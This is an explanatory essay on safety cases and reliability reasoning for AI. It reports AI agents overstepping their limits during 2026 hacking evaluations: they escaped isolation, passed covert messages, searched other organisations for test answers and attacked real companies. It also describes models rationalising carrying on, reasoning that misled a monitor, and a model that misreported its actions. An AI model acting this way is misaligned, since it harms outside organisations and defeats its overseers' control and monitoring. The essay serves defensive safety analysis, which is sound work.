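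Shared causes also make the accident record harder to interpret. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The international target for existing plants was less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, we would expect 1.4 cases. Not counting several smaller fuel accidents, there had been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If we treat these as five independent events, the chance of seeing at least five at that rate is about 1.4%, which is strong evidence that the industry missed its target. If we count Fukushima as one accident, the chance of seeing at least three is 17%, and the evidence is weak. The second calculation is closer to the truth because one wave caused all three reactor failures at Fukushima.

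### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Developers switch off many safeguards in these tests to learn what a model can do, so the main protection left is isolation from the internet. That isolation failed in every case below.

| Developer | What it relied on | What was missing or failed | What was shared |
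|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal test | Isolated virtual computers with restricted internet access | Usual safeguards and reasoning monitors were off; agents got past the isolation | One software-supply service and one login across many test runs |
| OpenAI, external test | Isolation run by a contractor | Internet access left open by mistake | The contractor, Irregular |
| Anthropic | Isolation run by a contractor | Internet access left open by mistake; usual safeguards were off; nobody monitored the logs in real time | Irregular, in all four incidents |
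| Meta | Isolation run by a contractor | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular |

In OpenAI's internal test, a single service undermined several kinds of isolation. The service supplied software packages to the test computers and could reach the internet. Agents that should have worked separately began using it to leave each other messages, and later found ways to get online through it. Some then searched other organisations' systems for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 10 and 13 July these agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

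OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, staff removed the shared login and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of the response didn't know how important the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

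The trouble was also concentrated in the hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with a solvable task had much less reason to look for answers elsewhere, so an average over all 898 tasks would hide the conditions that led to the incident.

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors, which read the text a model writes as it decides what to do, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. The result may therefore resemble a retest with the same planted changes, and it is limited evidence of how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar attack.

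Anthropic's incidents began with simpler mistakes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with the contractor. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application. Careful checks of the internet connections before testing, or live monitoring of the logs, might have prevented all three incidents, but neither company had done enough of either.

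The models' own judgement was the last layer. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but convinced itself that everything was simulated. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic initially presented this as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck.

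Anthropic also withdrew its early view that the incidents were mostly operational failures. It now says the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. A fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had repeatedly tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so.

Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Press reports that the model altered the other company's systems were still unconfirmed in August, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), and Meta had not published a full account. OpenAI said that the name of a fictional target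 in its external test matched a real web address, as in one of Anthropic's tests (quoted in Willison, 2026, a blog on AI and software).

The evidence about Google is much weaker. According to a news summary from the vendor Enterprise DNA, Google confirmed that its Gemini model left a test environment in May and entered three companies' systems. The summary doesn't explain which safeguards Google relied on, why they failed, or whether a contractor was involved, so the case can't support any conclusion about shared causes.

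The contractor's account connects most of the other cases. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular writes that the disclosures that followed Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue, and that it had used one test scenario with several customers. It had checked that the name of the scenario's fictional company didn't belong to a real one, but missed a little-known website. Competing developers, each with its own safety staff, shared a weakness because they had hired the same firm.

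### Would other safeguards have caught them?

Anthropic tested this by running two of its existing monitors on the records of its first three incidents. One monitor, from its coding product, judges each action before the model takes it and can block it. The other reviews records afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the blocking monitor would have stopped | Would the later review have flagged the incident? |
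|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | No, it flagged only about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes, it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had noticed |

Each monitor did badly on a different incident, so together they would probably have reacted to all three. Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often both would fail, and a later review might come too late to prevent harm. Still, this evidence is closer to the company's question than most of the experiments on exam answers or faulty programs, because it compares safeguards on the same dangerous actions.

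The review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. But removing the reasoning everywhere could have caused the monitor to miss the research model's incident, which it caught because of what that model wrote. The misleading code comment in the grid example presents the grid company with a similar choice. The company could use one check that reads comments and another that doesn't.

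Switching on every safeguard wouldn't have worked either. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but also the tests themselves, which asked the model to hack something. Irregular had the same difficulty with its logs, where nearly everything looks like an attack because the model is supposed to attack a simulated target.

Both developers have since added safeguards designed for these tests. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also redesigning its networks so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its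 account in late August.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has built monitors that halt a run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. It also set new requirements for contractors. Irregular plans to recheck the names in its scenarios before each run, because someone can register a matching website at any time.

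### What a few incidents show about rates

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, a rate of one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added so many records from activities where such incidents were much less likely. Neither rate is the chance that a model will attack a real organisation when a hacking test accidentally gives it internet access. To calculate that, we would need to know how many runs had such access and gave the model a reason to look beyond its intended target.

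Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the firm didn't say how many incidents there were in total, so outsiders can't check the rate. Even a rate that low wouldn't be very reassuring for a customer that runs thousands of simulations before each model's release. At 1 in 10,000, running 5,000 simulations would carry a 39% chance of at least one incident.

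Counting runs can also overstate the evidence. Four of the runs in Anthropic's incidents attacked the same company in the same scenario. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, so one agent's success made success more likely for the rest. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so a thousand agents that exchange messages don't count as a thousand trials.

The number of incidents developers have disclosed is also a minimum. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed the January incident. Its July report covered three organisations, and the two it had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers of its internal test, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the agents' messages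 began in May. The cluster of announcements that summer therefore reflects when companies searched, and can't show that incidents were becoming more frequent.

A few cases can disprove a claim that something never happens and can reveal shared causes that nobody had listed, but they are much less useful for showing that a repair has worked. If Anthropic's incident rate stayed at 3 in 141,006 runs, it would have an 81% chance of seeing no incidents in its next 10,000 hacking tests. By the rule of three, it would need about 141,000 runs without an incident to be confident that the rate had fallen below that level. It would have to restart the count if the models or the tests changed significantly.

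## Put the pieces together in a safety case

The grid company now has a fault tree, a test with planted changes, a list of shared causes and some operating records. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument for the company's claim that no more than one harmful change will go live every ten years.

AI developers borrowed the idea of a safety case from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI. It wrote that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, since a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably out of reach.

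### From the main claim down to the evidence

The author of a safety case splits the main claim into narrower claims, and keeps splitting until each one can rest directly on evidence. The claims at the bottom are *leaf claims*. A short version of the grid company's case has three:

- The agent proposes no more than ten harmful changes a year. The evidence is a year of logs, in which staff reviewed the blocked changes and a sample of those that went live.
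- The three checks together miss no more than 1 harmful change in 100. The evidence is a test in which four of 1,000 planted changes got past all three.
- No change can go live without passing all three checks. The evidence is an audit of the agent's account, and the failure of the company's own security staff to find a way round.

If all three claims are true, the company meets its limit of 0.1 harmful changes a year.

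*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds a *side-claim* to each step, stating why the evidence or the narrower claims are enough. For the planted test, the side-claim is that the planted changes resemble the ones the agent would really propose, in kind and in proportion. The company could easily leave this side-claim out because it sounds too obvious to write down, but if it's false, the test result is worthless.

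The paper follows Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby that keeps the logic of each step as simple as possible. If the narrower claims and the side-claim are all true, the claim above them must be true. A reviewer can then concentrate on whether the evidence is sound and the side-claims are true, instead of judging a chain of probable inferences.

Assurance 2.0 judges how much a piece of evidence is worth by comparing confidence in the claim before and after seeing it. Suppose the company was already 95% sure that its checks were good enough, and a test raised that to 96%. The test added only one percentage point, so a reviewer should ask why the company was already so confident, rather than ask about the test.

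### Doubts that could defeat the case

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if correct, breaks a step of the case. There are three kinds, and each could apply to the claim that the checks miss no more than 1 harmful change in 100. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of several harmful changes that got past every check last year. An undermining defeater is a doubt about the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that the engineer found out which changes the staff had planted. An undercutting defeater is a doubt about whether the evidence, even if accepted, supports the claim. For example, the test may have gone well but used planted changes that were too easy to catch.

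In Assurance 2.0, if reviewers confirm such a doubt, or investigate it and can't tell whether it's right, the claim loses its support, and so does every claim above it, up to the main one. To keep its safety claim, the company has to refute the doubt or change the system or the argument. If the doubt is minor, the company can instead record it as a *residual doubt* and explicitly accept the risk.

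The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which makes them bad at finding its defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend using people with the opposite aim, much as a court relies on opposing lawyers. The people who wrote the case attack it first, followed by colleagues who had no part in it, and then by outsiders. The paper mentions an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

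Residual doubts are hard to assess when the danger is new. In the cyber-misuse case that Barrett and colleagues examine, the developer can't test its model for kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet, so it promises to monitor for them after release. If the monitoring might be too slow, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, but nobody can say how much damage an unknown attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on the ability to recover. That seems sensible, but it requires a different argument and evidence to support it.

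They also tried to estimate how likely the defeaters are to be right, by having language models play a panel of experts and assess eight defeaters from a published version of the case. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme to get round fine-tuning, at 19%. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the prediction site Metaculus. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, described in the paper as an advantage. This consistency is only limited reassurance, because language models often make the same mistakes as each other, and a panel of them could give the same wrong answer ten times.

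### How doubt adds up

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk that the claim describes. Suppose the grid company is 95% confident that no more than 0.1 harmful changes a year will go live. The risk is the rate of harmful changes, which the company claims is at most 0.1 a year, and the 95% is how confident the company is in its argument for that limit. A company can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, the grid company might be 99% confident that no more than one harmful change a year will go live.

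Barrett and colleagues calculate confidence for one fragment of the cyber case. The fragment's claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. It has three leaf claims, with confidence levels that the paper made up for illustration:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (0.6).
- Staff update the safety case within five days of that (0.9).
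- The model goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false (0.8).

All three claims have to be true, because one, five and one add up to seven. A side-claim is that there is no delay between the steps.

The *product method* multiplies the confidence levels, like the success rates of parts in series. If we ignore all other doubts, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.43. The *sum-of-doubts method* adds up how far each claim falls short of certainty and subtracts the total from 1. Here that is 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.30. Once Barrett and colleagues include doubts about the side-claims, the product method gives 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts method gives zero.

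| Confidence in monitoring, updating and shutdown | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.6, 0.99, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The product rises by only 4 percentage points in the second row, where the developer has cut its doubt about updating tenfold, but by 22 in the third, where it has cut its doubt about monitoring fourfold. Even if the developer proved the other two claims beyond question, it could be at most 60% confident in the whole case until it reduced its doubt about monitoring.

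High confidence in the whole requires very high confidence in every part. The fragment's seven parts are three leaf claims, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that joins them. To be 95% confident in the fragment, the developer needs to be about 99.3% confident in each part, by either method. For a case with 50 parts, the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Few experts could tell whether they are 98% or 99.3% sure of something, but with seven parts, 98% confidence in each gives 87% overall by the product method, while 99.3% gives 95%.

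The product method assumes that the doubts are independent. The paper wrongly says the same of the sum-of-doubts method. The limits for steps in series apply here too, whether or not the claims are independent, so if the three confidence levels are right, the true figure lies between 0.30 and 0.6. Barrett and colleagues point out that one team and one budget might serve all three functions. The claims would then tend to be true or false together, which would raise the figure above 0.43.

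Both methods also penalise thorough work, because every doubt the author writes down lowers the result, while doubts the author never thought of don't affect it. A careless case with five claims can therefore score higher than a careful one with 50. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

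Many practitioners distrust these numbers. In interviews that the paper cites, 13 of 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion. Even the developers of Assurance 2.0 say that the absolute values mean little and are useful mainly for comparisons. That seems the right way to use them. The grid company can use the calculation to see which claim to work on next, but it shouldn't announce that it is 43% or 95% sure that its agent is safe.

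### Two arguments for one claim

A company can also support a claim with two separate arguments, either of which would be enough by itself. Engineers call this a *multi-legged argument*. *Multi-legged arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) compares it to building a system from two different programs. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are flawed. But the flaws may not be independent, for the same reasons that flaws in two programs may not be.

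A second piece of evidence adds little when it would probably have turned out well even if the claim it supports were false. Suppose a first test has left the grid company 90% confident that its checks are good. It now runs a second test, which good checks would pass 95% of the time. If the same staff write the second set of planted changes and make them as easy to catch as the first, bad checks might pass 90% of the time. Passing would then raise the company's confidence to only 90.5%. If the second test instead uses real mistakes that the agent made elsewhere, bad checks might pass only 10% of the time, and passing would raise confidence to 98.8%.

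Barrett and colleagues give the general rule as an equation, in which E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence and C is the claim:

> P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises confidence. It is largest when that evidence would be likely if the claim were true but is surprising given only the first piece. In the example, the company would have put its chance of passing the easy test at 94.5% before running it, so it learned almost nothing from passing.

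Shared assumptions limit how much extra arguments can add. Suppose each of two arguments still has a 10% chance of being flawed, but there is a 5% chance that both are flawed for the same reason, such as a wrong idea of what harmful changes look like. If their other flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is about 5.3%, rather than the 1% it would be if all their flaws were independent. Adding a third argument with the same assumption would only lower the chance that all of them are flawed to 5.0%, so the company would do better to test the assumption.

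*The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument with one leg based on testing and another on verification, meaning a proof that the program matches its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt by two thirds. Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when all its evidence is favourable.

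Favourable evidence can be so good that it gives reason to doubt the test that produced it. If the grid company's checks normally miss a few planted changes in every hundred, and a new test of 1,000 records no misses, the most likely explanation may be that the recording software is broken. The company would then also have reason to doubt any earlier tests that used the same software. Littlewood and Wright did not say how often this happens with real systems and experts.

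### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what to do about arguments that put a disaster's probability very low. One of their examples was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A calculation that puts such a risk at one in a million tells us the risk only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. So they split the risk in two:

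> risk = (chance the argument is sound) × (risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed) × (risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a safety case claims a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a million to the overall risk, and the chance that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million.

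More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. If the developer halves the claimed risk by improving its system, the total falls only from 11 in a million to 10.5. If an outside review halves the chance that the argument is flawed, it falls to 6. Past a certain point, then, checking the argument can do more for safety than further technical improvements to the system.

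The weak point of this correction is that it needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Finding a flaw doesn't provide that estimate, just as finding a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't show that the bridge will fall. The estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of similar systems, and there may be no such record for a new kind of AI. Still, leaving out the second term amounts to setting it at zero, which is much harder to defend than a rough guess.

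The grid company can apply the same formula to its assumption that the checks are independent. If the assumption is right, 0.01 harmful changes will go live each year. If 5% of harmful changes are hard cases, 0.37 will. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that hard cases are this common, it should expect 0.046 a year, and the average stays within the limit of 0.1 until that chance reaches 25%. But at 25%, there is one chance in four that the true rate is 0.37, nearly four times the limit. A regulator should say in advance whether the limit applies to the average or whether the company has to be, say, 95% sure of meeting it.

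### How much credit to give the model

The grid company's first leaf claim, that the agent proposes no more than ten harmful changes a year, relies on the agent's training. If the company couldn't rely on that training, it would have to assume that any of the agent's 10,000 proposals a year might be harmful. The checks could then miss no more than 1 in 100,000 harmful changes, instead of 1 in 100, and no test with a practical number of planted harmful changes could show a miss rate that low.

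Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety cases. At one end, the *dependability* perspective, the safety case relies only on what surrounds the AI. At the other, the *trustworthiness* perspective, it relies fully on the developer's careful training, fine-tuning and testing of the AI itself. They prefer to stay close to the dependability end. Engineers have long treated off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in much the same way, by building critical systems that don't depend on it behaving well.

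An outer guard can use AI, with a simpler guard checking it, and so on until the chain ends in a guard that engineers can fully analyse. In the grid example, that last guard could be an ordinary load calculation that blocks a change if the proposed settings would overheat any line. If the company ran it on the whole grid's current settings, it would catch the two breaker edits that were harmful only together.

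But someone has to be able to specify exactly what the guard should prevent. A line has a maximum temperature, but no such number defines bad medical advice or code with a subtle security hole. Some guards also need AI to detect what is happening, as when a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are needed for this reason, but they complain that the trustworthiness approach often lacks a realistic assessment of what harm is possible and how confident people need to be that it won't happen.

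A developer whose safety case relies on a model's training has to show again, for each new model, that the training worked. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse on alignment tests than the version before it. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but a safety case that carried over the earlier model's good results would have been wrong.

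### OpenAI's proposal

On the day news of the cancellation appeared, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documents for every major run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

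The technical part covers three safeguards. In *alignment training*, staff and AI agents look for flawed exercises that would reward a model for cheating, and track whether models detect that they are being tested. *Containment* isolates the model from other computers and the internet. *Monitoring* checks for misbehaviour as it happens, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert within a set time.

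The document has to cover all three safeguards, but a harmful action can provide evidence about them without getting past all three. In September 2026, containment failed when a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. So in this case, monitoring worked as a backup when containment failed.

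However, these layers are redundant only against harm that takes a while. In those 18 minutes, the model had time to query a public chatbot, and an action that did its damage in seconds would have been over before anyone saw the alert. Alignment could still have prevented such an action, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and leans heavily on security and isolation during research. Protection against fast harm during training therefore depends mostly on containment, and a safety case that counted three independent layers against it would be much too optimistic.

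Monitoring has three stages. Probes read the model's internal activity, then other models review its reasoning and actions, and then AI agents go through the full record and decide whether to involve a person. If each stage receives only what the previous one passed on, the later stages can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the probes missed. The automatic pause helps at the last step because it doesn't depend on somebody being awake to answer an alert.

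In the November post, OpenAI writes: "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm". This is a claim about dependence, and it needs evidence about how well each safeguard works in cases where another has already failed. The September incident is one such case. There are several reasons to expect the safeguards to fail together more often than chance would suggest:

- A model that hides its intentions has got past alignment training, and it also gives the monitors less to find. OpenAI says that a model which writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out.
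- More capable models may be better at escaping isolation, and they are also harder to watch. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on a later OpenAI proposal, says that the company has found monitoring more difficult as capabilities grow.
- The guards may resemble what they guard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

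OpenAI has tried to break some of these links. Its guidelines would stop the automated graders used in training from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them, so its alignment scores would improve as the monitors lost their best evidence. The guidelines also call for records that nobody can alter, so an agent that breaks out can't hide what it did. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape isolation or contact agents they should be cut off from, which tests containment against the abilities it has to withstand.

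These are good arguments about dependence, but they cover one link at a time. OpenAI says that it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. To support a numerical estimate, that evaluation would have to measure how often monitoring catches a model that has both escaped and stopped writing down its plans. A single incident isn't enough to estimate that rate. This one involved one kind of escape, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the model was trying to hide from the monitors.

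The rest of the proposal is close in spirit to Assurance 2.0. The fullest press account is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. Several senior people, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run that depends on the case. Assurance 2.0 would describe such a problem as a defeater that leaves the main claim unsupported.

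Any one veto is enough to stop a run, so the others serve as backups. But the people with vetoes all work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may well miss the same problem. Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He thinks OpenAI's list would be far better than current practice if the company fully carried it out, but doubts that everything on it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the list covers only the risks someone has thought of.

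Outsiders now examine part of the argument. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, as a complement to its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
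- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third of these four claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace, we would expect tests and internal records to show no subversion whether or not it happened. A reviewer who is only 60% sure of the fourth claim should therefore be much less reassured by good results on the second and third. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

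### What to ask before crediting a small improvement

Suppose a supplier offers the grid company a new version of its second model that misses 5% of harmful changes instead of 10%. The company wants to cite the improvement in its safety case and asks a reviewer how much it should count. The reviewer could ask the following questions.

- **Which leaf claim does it support?** The new model bears only on the claim that the checks together miss no more than 1 harmful change in 100. If the audit of the agent's account was the weakest part of the case, the case is still about as weak as it was.
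- **Which changes does it catch that the old model missed?** Suppose 5% of harmful changes are hard cases, as before. If the new model improves only on easy changes, the company's risk falls by less than 1%. If it misses half as many of both kinds, the risk is halved. If it catches every hard case and is hardly better on the rest, the risk falls by more than 99%. The supplier could truthfully advertise a miss rate of 5% in all three situations.
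- **How large was the test, and who chose the cases?** If the supplier tested 100 changes and the model missed five, a model no better than the old one would do at least as well about 6% of the time. If the supplier also trained the model on similar changes, the result says little about new ones.
- **What does it now share with the other parts?** The new model may come from the same developer as the agent, or run on the same server as the rules. The old model's record can't show whether that matters.
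- **How will people behave once they have it?** If the new model improves only on easy changes, and the engineer starts to approve everything it passes, the expected number of harmful changes that go live rises from 0.37 a year to 0.41. The reviewer should also ask whether the company plans to give the agent more work or wider permissions on the strength of the improvement.
- **Who has tried to show that the improvement isn't real?** The best person to ask is somebody who gains nothing from the purchase, and who can run the new model together with the other checks on cases that the supplier has never seen.
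- **When does the credit run out?** A new agent, a new version of the model or a new kind of task could each end it. The safety case should name the event and the person who has to repeat the test.
- **What happens if the answers are wrong?** If staff can spot a bad change on the running grid and restore the old software within minutes, the company can afford to be mistaken about the new model. If they can't, the money might be better spent on a way to do that.
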